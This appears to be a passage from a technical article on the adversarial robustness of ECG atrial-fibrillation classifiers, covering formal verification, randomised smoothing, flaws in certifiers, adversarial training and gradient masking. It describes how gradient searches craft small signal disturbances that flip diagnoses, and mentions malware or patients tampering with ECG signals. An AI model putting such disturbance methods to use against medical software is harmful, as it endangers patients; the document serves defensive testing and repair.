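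The choice of test set can also distort the result. Botos and colleagues trained 18 networks on the 2017 data and found that the division of recordings into training and test sets could affect performance more than the network's design. With everything else fixed, one division gave an average F1 above 0.9 and another gave about 0.5. With some divisions, even their best networks could not exceed 0.6. They attribute this to a tiny set of recordings, probably close to the boundary between classes, that must be in the training set for a network to do well. That explanation remains a conjecture, and because the divisions were extreme, these scores don't show how much the division usually matters.

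If it is right, a split that puts most of those recordings in the training set leaves the tester few to search around, which makes it too easy for the search to find nothing. The tester can avoid depending on one split by training ten networks, each without a different tenth of the data, and searching around each recording with the network that wasn't trained on it. The search would then cover all 758 AF recordings, and finding nothing would lower the limit for AF to about 0.4%. That limit would apply to networks trained this way on average, not to the single network that goes into the device.

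## Can it be proved that no sensitive region lies around a recording?

However long a gradient search runs, it tries only some of the allowed disturbances. A verifier is a program that calculates limits on the network's output that hold for all of them. Given a recording *x* and a cap of ε on the change at each sample, it tries to prove that

$$\text{verdict}(x+\delta)=\text{verdict}(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\text{ at every sample }i.$$

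The outcome is a proof, a counterexample (an allowed disturbance that changes the verdict), or no answer if time runs out or the limits are too loose. Getting no answer is therefore not evidence that the recording is unstable.

Ideally, the proof would cover every input that a reader would interpret the same way as the recording. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) starts with this requirement, then replaces it with a limit on the size of the change to make the problem manageable. Testers who search only among small changes make the same compromise.

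The claim is about the verdict, not the sensitivity *S*. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, a proof keeps the AF probability on one side of 0.5, which rules out a jump from near 0 to near 1. With the four classes of the 2017 data, AF can be the most probable class at any probability above 0.25, so a proven AF verdict still allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.26. To find *S*, a tester can use the verifier to compute limits on the AF log-odds instead. If a search finds a change of 0.30 and the verifier shows that no change exceeds 0.35, *S* is between 0.30 and 0.35.

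### Interval bounds

The simplest verifier follows the range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Take the steep toy network at an irregularity *r* of 0.60 and a P-wave visibility *q* of 0.30, and let each input move by up to 0.05:

| Quantity | Calculated range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = *r* − *q* | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| *h*₁ = max(0, *d*) | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
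| *h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 0.1) | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| *h*₁ − *h*₂ | −0.10 to 0.30 | always 0.10 |
| *z* = −4 + 80(*h*₁ − *h*₂) | −12 to 20 | always 4 |

The subtraction makes the limits too wide. To get the lower limit, the calculation subtracts the largest *h*₂ from the smallest *h*₁, but these two values can't occur together because both units depend on the same *d*. The resulting limits are correct but useless because they allow any AF probability from 0.000006 to almost 1, while the network returns 0.982 for every input in the range.

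In a deeper network, the next layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and adds its own error. *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) describes how this error accumulates and grows toward the output.

Better verifiers store each unit's limits as weighted sums of the inputs instead of as two numbers, so they keep track of how the units vary together. In the toy example, both units are on throughout the range, so *h*₁ = *d* and *h*₂ = *d* − 0.1. The *d* cancels, and the log-odds come out as exactly 4. If a unit is on for some allowed inputs and off for others, its output has a bend that the verifier has to enclose between straight lines, which makes the limits somewhat looser again.

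### Splitting into cases

An exact solver removes the remaining slack by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. At *r* = 0.56 and *q* = 0.40, for example, *d* can range from 0.06 to 0.26, so the second unit may be on or off. Interval bounds give log-odds from −12 to 16.8. The solver instead considers two cases:

- If *d* is at most 0.1, the second unit is off and *z* = −4 + 80*d*, which lies between 0.8 and 4.
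- If *d* is at least 0.1, both units are on and *z* = 4.

The log-odds never fall below 0.8, so the classification is always AF. Within each case the network is a weighted sum, and standard methods find its exact minimum. A common formulation is a mixed-integer linear program, which gives each undecided unit a yes-or-no variable.

However, each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Branch-and-bound reduces the work by calculating quick limits first, splitting into further cases only where those limits don't give an answer, and dropping each case as soon as they do. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with linear limits and won the field's competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026).

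Exact solvers can run out of time even on small networks. Baninajjar and colleagues ran a solver called Marabou on a network with 100 hidden units that reads handwritten digits. For each of 200 images, they checked whether any allowed disturbance could make the network output each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 1,800 cases. With a limit of 600 seconds per image, Marabou proved stability in 41 cases, found a counterexample in 805 and ran out of time in 954. On larger networks, it ran out of time in more than three quarters of cases. The AF network that Ivaturi and colleagues examined has 144,000 units in its first layer alone.

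A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the units. In the first toy example, dividing each input's range into five gives 25 small boxes. Plain interval bounds put the log-odds between 0.8 and 7.2 in every box, which proves that the verdict is the same throughout. For a recording with 9,000 samples, the same division would give 5⁹⁰⁰⁰ boxes. Splitting is much easier for a recording fault with one setting, such as a baseline wander of fixed frequency and timing whose amplitude can be anything from 0 to 300 microvolts. If that is the only disturbance, the verifier can cut the amplitude range into slices and calculate limits on the log-odds for each slice. Halving the width of the slices only doubles the work. Unlike a grid scan, this also covers the amplitudes between the grid points.

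The network is only part of the software, though. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) worked on a program that detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels from time series. Each of its two networks has a single hidden layer of 10 units, small enough that Marabou always reached an answer. But the program first turns the raw series into histograms, and they could not verify that step. An AF product typically filters and standardises the recording before passing it to the network. A verifier can treat a simple filter as one more layer of weighted sums. Standardising is harder to verify, because the software divides by a standard deviation that changes with the disturbance.

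### Lipschitz bounds

A much cheaper method needs only the margin and a limit on steepness. Suppose that *K* is a Lipschitz constant for the log-odds, so that a disturbance with total energy ‖δ‖ can change them by at most *K*‖δ‖. At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes when the log-odds cross 0, so it cannot change for any disturbance smaller than

$$\text{safe radius}=\frac{|z(x)|}{K}.$$

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) explains how to calculate such a constant. A program finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplies these factors together. Units that replace negative values with zero never stretch a change, so the program can ignore them.

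In the toy network, the first layer can double a change and the last can multiply it by 113, so *K* is 226. At *r* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.30, the log-odds are 4 and the safe radius is 4/226, or 0.018. The nearest input with a different verdict is 0.177 away, ten times the safe radius. Bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds accounts for a factor of 2 in this difference, and assuming the network's steepest slope at an input where the network is flat accounts for a factor of 5.

 

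The program calculates the Lipschitz constant *K* only once, so checking each new recording is fast and takes a single division. The constant also covers recordings that nobody has made yet. To raise a probability from 0.02 to 0.98, a disturbance must shift the log-odds by 7.8, so no disturbance with a total energy below 7.8/*K* can do this to any recording. For ten seconds of ECG with 3,000 samples, a change of 10 microvolts in every sample has a total energy of 548 microvolts. Ruling out the jump for a disturbance of that size requires a *K* below 0.014 per microvolt. The product over many layers is usually far too large for this unless training has kept it small. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) describes one such exception, an arrhythmia classifier built from layers with limited slopes.

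### Randomised smoothing

Another method avoids the weights altogether. The software makes many copies of the recording, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the majority verdict. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ at each sample and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets the majority verdict, that verdict cannot change for any disturbance with a total energy below

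$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The formula comes from the case where the boundary between AF and the other verdicts is flat. If 99% of the noisy copies then fall on the AF side, the recording lies 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, because 1% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that the guarantee holds for any network, however large, and that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the network.

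With noise of 50 microvolts, the formula gives these radii for a recording of 3,000 samples:

| Majority share | Radius (total energy, microvolts) | Same radius spread evenly (microvolts per sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 64 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 116 | 2.1 |
| 0.999 | 155 | 2.8 |
| 0.9999 | 186 | 3.4 |

All of these fall well short of the 548 microvolts needed to cover a change of 10 microvolts in every sample. Running more copies hardly helps. The software has to estimate the share from a finite number of copies and use a cautious lower limit, as *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 copies that all agree give a radius of 123 microvolts, and 100,000 give about 190.

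The other way to enlarge the radius is to add more noise. Even if the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies the same way, a radius of 548 requires noise of about 144 microvolts. For a recording with a standard deviation of 200 microvolts, that is stronger than the noise that obscured the P waves in Li and colleagues' example. The network could still use the spacing of the R peaks, but for a patient whose diagnosis depends on a faint P wave, its verdict would probably be stable yet unreliable.

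In *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on time series from sensors and body movements. For hand movements, raising the noise from 0.1 to 1.6 increased a convolutional network's average radius from 0.23 to 2.08 and lowered its accuracy only from 82.3% to 78.5%. For a chlorine sensor, the radius rose from 0.14 to 3.23, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 54.8%. The radius of 3.23 is of little use, since a network that put every series in the same class would have an unlimited radius.

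Smoothing's guarantee also applies only to the majority verdict across noisy copies of a recording, so a hospital would have to run the network on a thousand or more copies of every recording. Kumar, Levine and colleagues point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that most versions of smoothing give no information about the underlying network's confidence.

Percentile smoothing fills that gap by using the median score of the noisy copies instead of their majority verdict. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anomaly detection. After a disturbance with total energy *r*, the median stays between the percentiles Φ(−*r*/σ) and Φ(*r*/σ) of the scores for the original recording's noisy copies. For noise of σ = 50 microvolts and a disturbance of *r* = 116, these are the 1st and 99th percentiles. If an AF network's log-odds are below −5 for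 1% of the noisy copies and above −3 for another 1%, the median stays between −5 and −3, which keeps the corresponding AF probability below 0.05. These bounds directly limit the sensitivity *S* of the smoothed score.

Ordinary smoothing treats all directions alike, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that certify regions of other shapes. A tester could also fix the shape of a baseline wander and randomise only its amplitude. With a standard deviation of 100 microvolts and a majority share of 0.99, the verdict would be certified not to change for wander of up to 233 microvolts. Because only the amplitude varies, this limit doesn't shrink when the wander is spread over 3,000 samples.

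### Proofs for heart and brain signals

The main published results on physiological signals come from work that Baninajjar and colleagues first circulated in 2023. They changed trained networks to make them easier to verify. Their program shrinks the weights as much as it can, layer by layer, setting many to zero without changing the network's classification of any validation example. Interval-style limits then overcount fewer terms.

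They trained a separate small network for each patient:

| | Abnormal heartbeats (ECG) | Epileptic seizures (EEG) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14 | 23 |
| Input values | 320 | 2,048 |
| Convolutional layers | 1, with 3 filters | 2, with 3 and 5 filters |
| Further hidden layer | 40 units | 40 units |
| Largest change tested per input value | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy before and after | 91.5%, 92.0% | 85.7%, 82.5% |
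| Largest increase in examples certified | 34 times | 24 times |

If the inputs were standardised from signals with a standard deviation of 200 microvolts, the largest changes would be 40 microvolts for the ECG and 2 microvolts for the EEG.

Baninajjar and colleagues plot the shares of examples certified as curves and give only the ratios as numbers. A ratio can be large because very few examples were certified to begin with. Their largest ratio on handwritten digits, 76, came from an increase from 1 certified image to 76, out of 200. The ratios therefore show that the method makes proofs easier to find, but not that it certifies most heartbeats at the larger disturbances.

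The share of images certified also depends on the verifier. For one of the paper's digit networks with a cap of 0.01, the verifier ERAN certified 22.5% of the images in an average of 16 seconds each, while the paper's own verifier, SafeDeep, certified 73% in 240 seconds. ERAN therefore failed to certify at least half of the images even though they were stable.

These ECG networks also differ greatly from an AF detector. Their input is 320 values at 360 samples a second, which covers 0.9 seconds, or about one heartbeat, so they receive no information about the spacing of beats over time. They have at most about 1,000 hidden units. Newer figures for the share of ECG or EEG recordings certified are hard to find. A published proof for a full-sized AF network reading 10 or 30 seconds would be a considerable advance.

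### Shifts in time

Delaying a recording by one sample changes it by more than a 10-microvolt cap allows, so the certificates described so far don't cover such delays. Liu and colleagues offer what they call the first certificate for dynamic time warping, the stretch-tolerant distance mentioned earlier. They convert a smoothing radius *r* into a distance of this kind. For each time point, they find the largest difference between the signal's value and any other within a few steps, then combine these differences into a total energy, *R*. The certified distance is above zero only if *r* is larger than *R*.

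Three anomaly detectors were tested on data such as spacecraft measurements and credit card payments, in windows of 50 time points. The share of windows with a certificate above zero ranged from 11% to almost 100%, depending on the detector and the data.

An ECG would be a hard case. On the upstroke of a steep R wave, about nine neighbouring pairs of samples differ by 110 microvolts. For 12 beats in ten seconds, those steps alone give an *R* of about 1,100 microvolts, even if the warping can move a sample by only one place. The smoothing radius in the earlier example was 116 microvolts, so the certificate would be zero. The formula for larger radii also seems too generous. An altered signal that goes slightly beyond the allowed range at many time points can leave the region covered by the original certificate at a calculated distance of only *r* − *R*, generally less than the formula gives.

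A tester doesn't need any of this for whole-sample delays of a fixed window. At 300 samples a second, there are only 30 possible delays of up to a tenth of a second, so running the network on each one is a complete proof.

### Different seeds, different shares

Retraining a network with a different random seed can greatly change the share of inputs that a verifier certifies. Le and Cao trained ten copies of a small image network on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and stopped training each copy once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images for every copy, with a limit of five minutes per image. At a cap of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between copies. The copies' accuracies varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

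The variation was smaller on a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, where the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed to improve certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

Some of the variation might reflect how hard each copy is to verify, since an image counts as certified only if the verifier finishes in time. The digit results also come from the caps at which some copies were mostly certified and others mostly not, where differences are easiest to see. Still, the finding fits what Jia and colleagues saw in ECG networks, where scores varied far more between seeds under baseline drift than on clean recordings.

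A developer might respond by training ten networks from different seeds and keeping the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. They split their 100 images into halves and checked whether networks with many certificates on one half also had many on the other. This held for the digit images, but much less reliably for the Mars images. Each certificate remains valid for its own network, however that network was chosen. The developer only has to measure the share of recordings that get certificates again on new recordings, and start again after retraining.

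### Errors in the certifiers

A proof is also only as good as the program that produces it. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable faults in a published Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues:

- It calculated constants that were far too small for networks with very small weights in one layer.
- It certified any input for which all the class scores were equal, at any size of disturbance.
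- Rounding could make it calculate a constant of 0 for networks with tiny weights.

To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit-classification network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. Like the earlier rescaling of the toy network, this leaves the outputs unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and stable. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

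They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, but it handles only networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which excludes most AF networks in their current form. The network itself still runs with rounded numbers.

Rounding affects other methods too. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) constructs a simple classifier that receives false certificates, and proposes a correction that is about as fast when the inputs take only a limited set of values. The 2017 recordings meet that condition because they store whole microvolts. The corrected certificates were very similar to the old ones for the ordinary image classifiers tested. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to provoke rounding errors,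 on which 3% of the verifiers' results were wrong.

A gradient search is a useful check on the certification. If a tester searches within the certified radius around each of a few hundred recordings and finds even one change in the network's classification, either the certifier or its setup is wrong.

### Stable and wrong

A certificate doesn't show that the verdict is correct. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on credit card payments, 99.86% of the windows had a certificate above zero, but the detector's F1 score was 0.003.

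Stability is an error when a disturbance removes evidence that should change the verdict. In the noisy strip described earlier, a disturbance of 50 microvolts can erase the only sign of a P wave. A certificate covering disturbances up to that size would prove that the network gives the same verdict with and without the P wave, though a cardiologist would change hers.

Except for global Lipschitz bounds, certificates also cover only the surroundings of one recording. The same patient's next recording will differ by far more than 10 microvolts at most samples, so it needs its own proof. Separate proofs for two faults also don't cover the faults occurring together. In the invented example with two settings, a verifier could certify the recording against 400 microvolts of wander alone and against a later start of the window alone, but the two together raised the AF probability to 0.94. Only an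 attempted proof that let both settings vary at once would have failed and so revealed the problem.

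## What can a developer do with the sensitive cases once they are found?

A search gives the developer a list of pairs, each made up of a recording and a disturbed copy that receives a very different AF probability. Retraining on the whole list would be a mistake. If a disturbance erased the only visible P wave, for example, training the network to give the recording and its copy the same score would teach it to ignore P waves.

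### Sorting the cases

Cardiologists should read the original and disturbed strips separately and in random order. If their diagnosis changes with the disturbance, the change in the network's probability may be correct. If they disagree about the original strip, the network is wrong to give it an extreme probability, and a label such as "uncertain" may help more than repairing the network.

For the remaining cases, the developer asks whether the disturbance can occur in use. Baseline drift and a late start certainly can. A pattern fitted to the network's gradient occurs only if someone inserts it, but people have motives to do so. Wiedeman and Wang describe clinics that already bill for unnecessary diagnoses, and malware that could trigger a profitable diagnosis by altering a signal on its way to the software. Alsuleman and colleagues describe a hypothetical watch that ranks patients waiting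 for an ECG, and note that patients could tamper with their own signal to move up the queue.

Whether the change crosses the decision threshold depends on where the threshold is, and that should reflect the harm of each error. Let *M* be the harm of missing a case of AF and *F* the harm of a false alarm. If the network's probabilities match real frequencies, reporting AF does less expected harm than staying silent when

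$$p\,M>(1-p)\,F,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.2. A jump from 0.03 to 0.30 then changes the report, while a jump from 0.30 to 0.90 doesn't, although its *S* is more than twice as large. If the device ranks patients by score instead, both jumps matter.

The size of *M* and *F* depends on what happens after the software gives its result. AF contributes to one in five strokes in Britain, according to Alsuleman and colleagues, and perhaps half a million people there have it without knowing. A false alarm exposes a patient to the bleeding risk of blood thinners only if it leads someone to prescribe them. If a person must first confirm AF on an ECG, most false alarms lead only to an appointment and some worry, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may not be checked again. That is a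 reason to repair the cases where the AF finding disappears before those where it appears.

The stroke figures may also overstate the harm of a missed case. Wiedeman and Wang cite a randomised trial in which continuous monitoring for AF with an implanted recorder did not reduce strokes among people with at least one stroke risk factor. Finding a brief episode in such a patient may therefore prevent less harm than finding AF that is present all day.

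Alsuleman and colleagues use a risk register in which each risk is scored from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, and the developer chooses to tolerate, terminate, treat or transfer it. A drift that hides AF might score 4 for severity and 3 for likelihood, while a gradient-fitted disturbance with the same effect might score 4 and 1. The second case is still worth recording because it shows that the network's output depends on something faint in the input. Wiedeman and Wang point out that nothing guarantees that ordinary recording conditions will never produce a similar change.

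### Training on disturbed recordings

The most direct repair is adversarial training. At each training step, the program searches for a damaging disturbance to each recording, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the disturbed copy the correct label. Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, gave original and disturbed recordings equal weight:

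$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,L(W,x_{\text{adv}},y)+\tfrac12\,L(W,x,y)\Big].$$

Here *W* stands for the weights, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the training loss. The program has to create *x*_adv afresh at every step because the weights change, and a disturbance that caused an error before the change may not cause one afterward.

Shao and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a first network's probabilities become the labels for a second network of the same design. A strip labelled "AF" might be relabelled "0.7 AF, 0.3 other rhythm", which should make the second network less prone to overconfidence. Their own method, adversarial distillation, adds disturbed recordings to the training of both networks. Two other methods add a penalty to the training loss. One penalizes steep slopes, and the other penalizes changes in the class scores that are large relative to the scores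 themselves.

They used the 2017 recordings, the 13-layer design that Han and colleagues had attacked, and Han's smooth search. They trained each version five times and tested it twice. The old disturbances came from a search on an unrepaired network, and the new ones from a search on the repaired network itself. All versions classified about 86% or 87% of undisturbed recordings correctly. The table gives their accuracy on disturbed ones:

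| Repair | Old disturbances | New disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Penalty on steep slopes | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Penalty on relative score changes | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. Distillation adds 2.3 percentage points under the new search but requires training two networks instead of one.

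The way the data were split may have inflated these results. Shao and colleagues doubled the AF recordings and added copies of the noisy recordings to balance the classes, and only then split the collection into 90% for training and 10% for testing. If the split was random, about nine in ten AF recordings in the test set had a copy in the training set, so the network had already been trained on disturbed versions of the same recordings. The benefit is probably real, because Wiedeman and Wang found a similar one with the same design. Their adversarially trained group of three networks kept an accuracy of 79.5% under smooth disturbances of up to 10 microvolts.

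### Searching again after retraining

A developer can't test a repair just by rerunning the disturbances she found before it. On those disturbances, the penalty on steep slopes appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy, but under a new search the network's accuracy fell to that of an unrepaired one. Shao and colleagues also tested the repaired networks on disturbed recordings that a verdict-only search had found using the unrepaired networks, with 250 to 300 recordings per network. Every repaired version classified 88% to 92% of these correctly, including the two that did badly under the new search.

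Repairing a network can move a sensitive region without shrinking it. This can happen in the steep toy network, where the AF probability rises only as *d* (irregularity minus P-wave visibility) goes from 0 to 0.1. A search that can change *d* by up to 0.1 therefore finds a corner case at *d* = −0.01. Retraining could fix this case by shifting the rise to between 0.1 and 0.2. The probability at *d* = −0.01 would then stay at 0.018 under every allowed disturbance, but the probability at *d* = 0.21, which was stable before, could fall from 0.982 to 0.039.

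A better repair spreads the rise over a wider range, as in the gentler toy network, where the largest possible jump is 0.38 instead of 0.96. This still does not change which inputs can switch verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because both networks cross it at *d* = 0.05. The developer therefore has to decide whether she wants smaller jumps in the probability or fewer changes of verdict, and measure that.

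Sensitive regions can also move when she retrains for another reason, such as new data or a different random seed. The old cases are still worth keeping to check quickly that a known fault has not returned. She should then run the full search on recordings that were not used in the repair. If she trains on disturbed copies of her 853 test recordings, she can no longer use those recordings to estimate how common corner cases are.

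### Networks that use different features

To make the members of a group learn different features, Wiedeman and Wang trained three networks one after another. While training the second, the program repeatedly tried to predict its last-layer features from those of the first, using a linear fit, and added a penalty based on *R*², the share of the variation that the fit explained:

$$\text{penalty}=-\lambda\log(1-R^2).$$

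The penalty is zero when the first network's features are no help in predicting the second's, and grows without limit as the two sets become interchangeable. For the third network, the program averages the penalty over the two earlier ones. The penalty added about 10 minutes to almost six hours of training per network, while adversarial training added two hours.

In a second method, one network reads the full signal and the other two read different parts of its frequency range. The group's output is the average of the three sets of probabilities. The search was designed against the whole group, and switched to another member at each of its 20 steps. The table gives the accuracy on the 2017 data under smooth disturbances, by the cap in microvolts:

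| Group of three networks | No disturbance | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Different features | 84.4% | 68.5% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| Different features and frequencies | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training and different features | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 29.0% |

Using different features did not change accuracy when disturbances were capped at 10 microvolts. It helped at larger caps, mostly in combination with adversarial training, but a disturbance of 50 or 100 microvolts can erase or imitate a P wave, so some of the resulting changes in classification may be justified.

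Wiedeman and Wang also note that even their ordinary group resisted attack far better than the single network that Han and colleagues attacked, and conclude that several networks are harder to fool than one. Part of the difference may come from the search, because Wiedeman and Wang divided 20 steps among three networks, about seven each, while Han and colleagues used 60 steps on one.

Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on undisturbed recordings from the 2017 data, but on the twelve-lead CPSC2018 collection it cut that accuracy from 80.3% to 58.4%. Wiedeman and Wang think their networks were too small to fit the more complicated boundaries that twelve leads require. A hospital is unlikely to accept such a loss in return for stability, so a developer has to measure accuracy on both undisturbed and disturbed recordings in her own data.

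### Limits on steepness, and gradients that mislead

CASLCNet, the arrhythmia classifier that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, limits the slopes of its last layers. Each unit *u* in those layers compares its inputs with a stored list of weights and outputs the largest difference plus a constant:

$$u=\max_i|x_i-w_i|+b.$$

If no input to the unit changes by more than 0.01, none of the differences can change by more than 0.01, and neither can the largest of them. The same limit holds through any number of such layers. But the convolutional layers before them have no such limit, so a tiny change in the ECG's voltage can still cause a large change in the features that enter these layers. To counter this, CASLCNet learns which filters matter for each class and weakens the others, which disturbances tend to activate. Chen and colleagues combined both measures with a form of adversarial training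 that gives extra weight to misclassified recordings.

The results on single heartbeats look plausible. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.3% at a cap of 0.1, the size used in training, and to 23.2% at 0.3. The headline score of 91.03% combines the accuracy on undisturbed beats with the average accuracy over a range of caps, so it is not an accuracy under attack. The published number can be reproduced only if the average stops at 0.1, which leaves out the two caps where the network did worst.

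The CPSC2018 results are harder to believe. For a lead whose tallest peak is 1 millivolt, a cap of 0.01 is 10 microvolts. The network classified 84.9% of undisturbed recordings correctly, and these were the results of four searches:

| Search | Cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 0.01 | 86.7% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 0.01 | 84.9% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 74.7% |
| Repeated steps that also follow earlier gradients | 0.01 | 61.3% |

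Every disturbance allowed at a cap of 0.01 is also allowed at 0.1. One search brought accuracy down to 61.3% at 0.01, so a perfect search at 0.1 would bring it to 61.3% or lower. PGD only brought it to 74.7%, so it missed many disturbances that cause errors. The single-step search even raised accuracy, which a search meant to cause errors should not do. Most likely, CASLCNet's gradients point some searches in the wrong direction. Its headline score on this collection, 83.01%, depends on PGD and is therefore probably much too high.

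A defence that hides gradients this way leaves the instability in place and stops a gradient-based search from finding it. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every sample to the nearest 20 microvolts. The output doesn't change between rounding thresholds, so the gradient there is zero and the search never moves. But a sample at 109 microvolts rounds to 100 and one at 111 rounds to 120, so a change of 2 microvolts can reach the network as a change of 20.

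Distillation can have a similar effect through its temperature, a number *T* that divides all the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Shao and colleagues derive that a larger *T* shrinks the gradients of the probabilities, and conclude that the network becomes insensitive to small changes. For a given set of weights, that conclusion fails for the verdict, which the division cannot change. If a developer trains with a temperature of 20 and removes the division afterwards, log-odds of 2 become 40, far beyond the point where rounding sets the gradient of the probability to zero. (Shao and colleagues used a temperature of 1 unless they stated otherwise, and at 1 the division has no effect.)

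Wiedeman and Wang report that early defences which obscured the gradient stopped only weak attackers. A tester can look for several warning signs:

- A single step causes as many errors as a long search, or more.
- Accuracy stops falling as the cap grows, although a large enough disturbance can turn any recording into any other.
- A verdict-only search succeeds where a gradient search fails.
- Disturbances made for another network work better than those made for this one.

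Some of these signs have harmless causes. For example, in Shao and colleagues' tests, accuracy levelled off as the cap rose towards 25. Their search took 20 steps of 1 unit, so it could not move any sample by more than 20, even when the cap was higher.

The remedy depends on what blocks the gradient. If it is a rounding step, the tester can calculate the gradient as if rounding left the signal unchanged, then check each disturbance on the real software. If that doesn't work, she can use a search that needs only the network's final classification. Shao and colleagues describe an ECG network by Yang and colleagues that has no usable gradients, so the usual gradient searches fail on it. Yang's team tested it with HopSkipJump, a search of this kind that needs no gradients, and it fooled the network only with changes that people could see. That result is better evidence of stability than a gradient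 search that finds nothing.

### Borderline recordings and heartbeat masks

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, the study of children with congenital heart disease, focuses training on the recordings with the most uncertain scores. The program selects the most uncertain 30% anew in each training round, because the ranking changes as the network's weights change. It uses the encoder and decoder described earlier to make damaging but plausible versions of these recordings, then trains on a mixture of the altered versions and the originals.

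The network detects a weak left ventricle, not AF. Its developers had 124,265 ECGs for training but used only a tenth of them to imitate a small hospital. For children with pacemakers, a rare group, disturbing only the uncertain recordings raised the AUC for moderate weakness from 0.64 to 0.73. Disturbing all recordings gave 0.69, and disturbing the raw voltages gave 0.68.

These gains were measured on ordinary test recordings, and the study doesn't report accuracy under attack. It therefore shows that the method makes better use of scarce data, but not that it removes sensitive regions. Selecting cases by uncertainty also misses corner cases that the network classifies confidently.

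*CPR*, a 2025 method by Jia and Liao, separates the heartbeat waves from the background. They report that it matches the certified robustness of randomised smoothing while running the network only once, whereas randomised smoothing needs many noisy copies of each recording. On the PTB-XL collection, both methods reached an F1 of 0.632 under smooth disturbances found by one search. This shows that they performed equally well against that search, but not that their certified robustness is equal, because a certificate is a proven radius and *CPR* doesn't provide one.

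The paper doesn't state the cap or the number of steps behind those scores, or whether the search used *CPR*'s own gradients. Adversarial training did better, with 0.712, and its F1 on undisturbed recordings was 0.795, almost the same as the ordinary network's 0.796. The trained network also needs only one run per recording, so the extra computation is done by the developer during training and not by the hospital. *CPR* depends heavily on one part of its training, which keeps the heartbeat features constant when the program swaps in another background. Without that part, its F1 under attack was 0.273, below the ordinary network's 0.532.

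Jia and Liao's supporting proof covers only disturbances that lie entirely outside the P, QRS and T waves, and only for a simplified layer. That boundary could be awkward for AF because fibrillatory waves continue between heartbeats, so a mask that removes the signal there might also remove evidence of AF.

Of the repairs tested so far, adversarial training has the best evidence for AF networks, because it kept most of its benefit in two separate studies that ran their searches on the repaired networks. Neither study reports how many recordings still had a large *S* for AF after the repair.

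### Help from outside the network

A developer can also leave some instability in the network and stop it from reaching the patient. One way is to refer doubtful recordings to a person. With a group of *K* networks, Wiedeman and Wang measure doubt by how much the members disagree:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

In this two-class version, *H* is the entropy, which is largest at a probability of 0.5, and p̄ is the average probability. If three networks return 0.98, 0.97 and 0.03 for one recording, the average is 0.66 and *I* is 0.52. If all three return 0.66 for another, the average is the same but *I* is zero. The first recording needs a reader because the networks' probabilities conflict. The second is also uncertain, but the networks all give the same probability, so the developer needs a separate rule to refer it.

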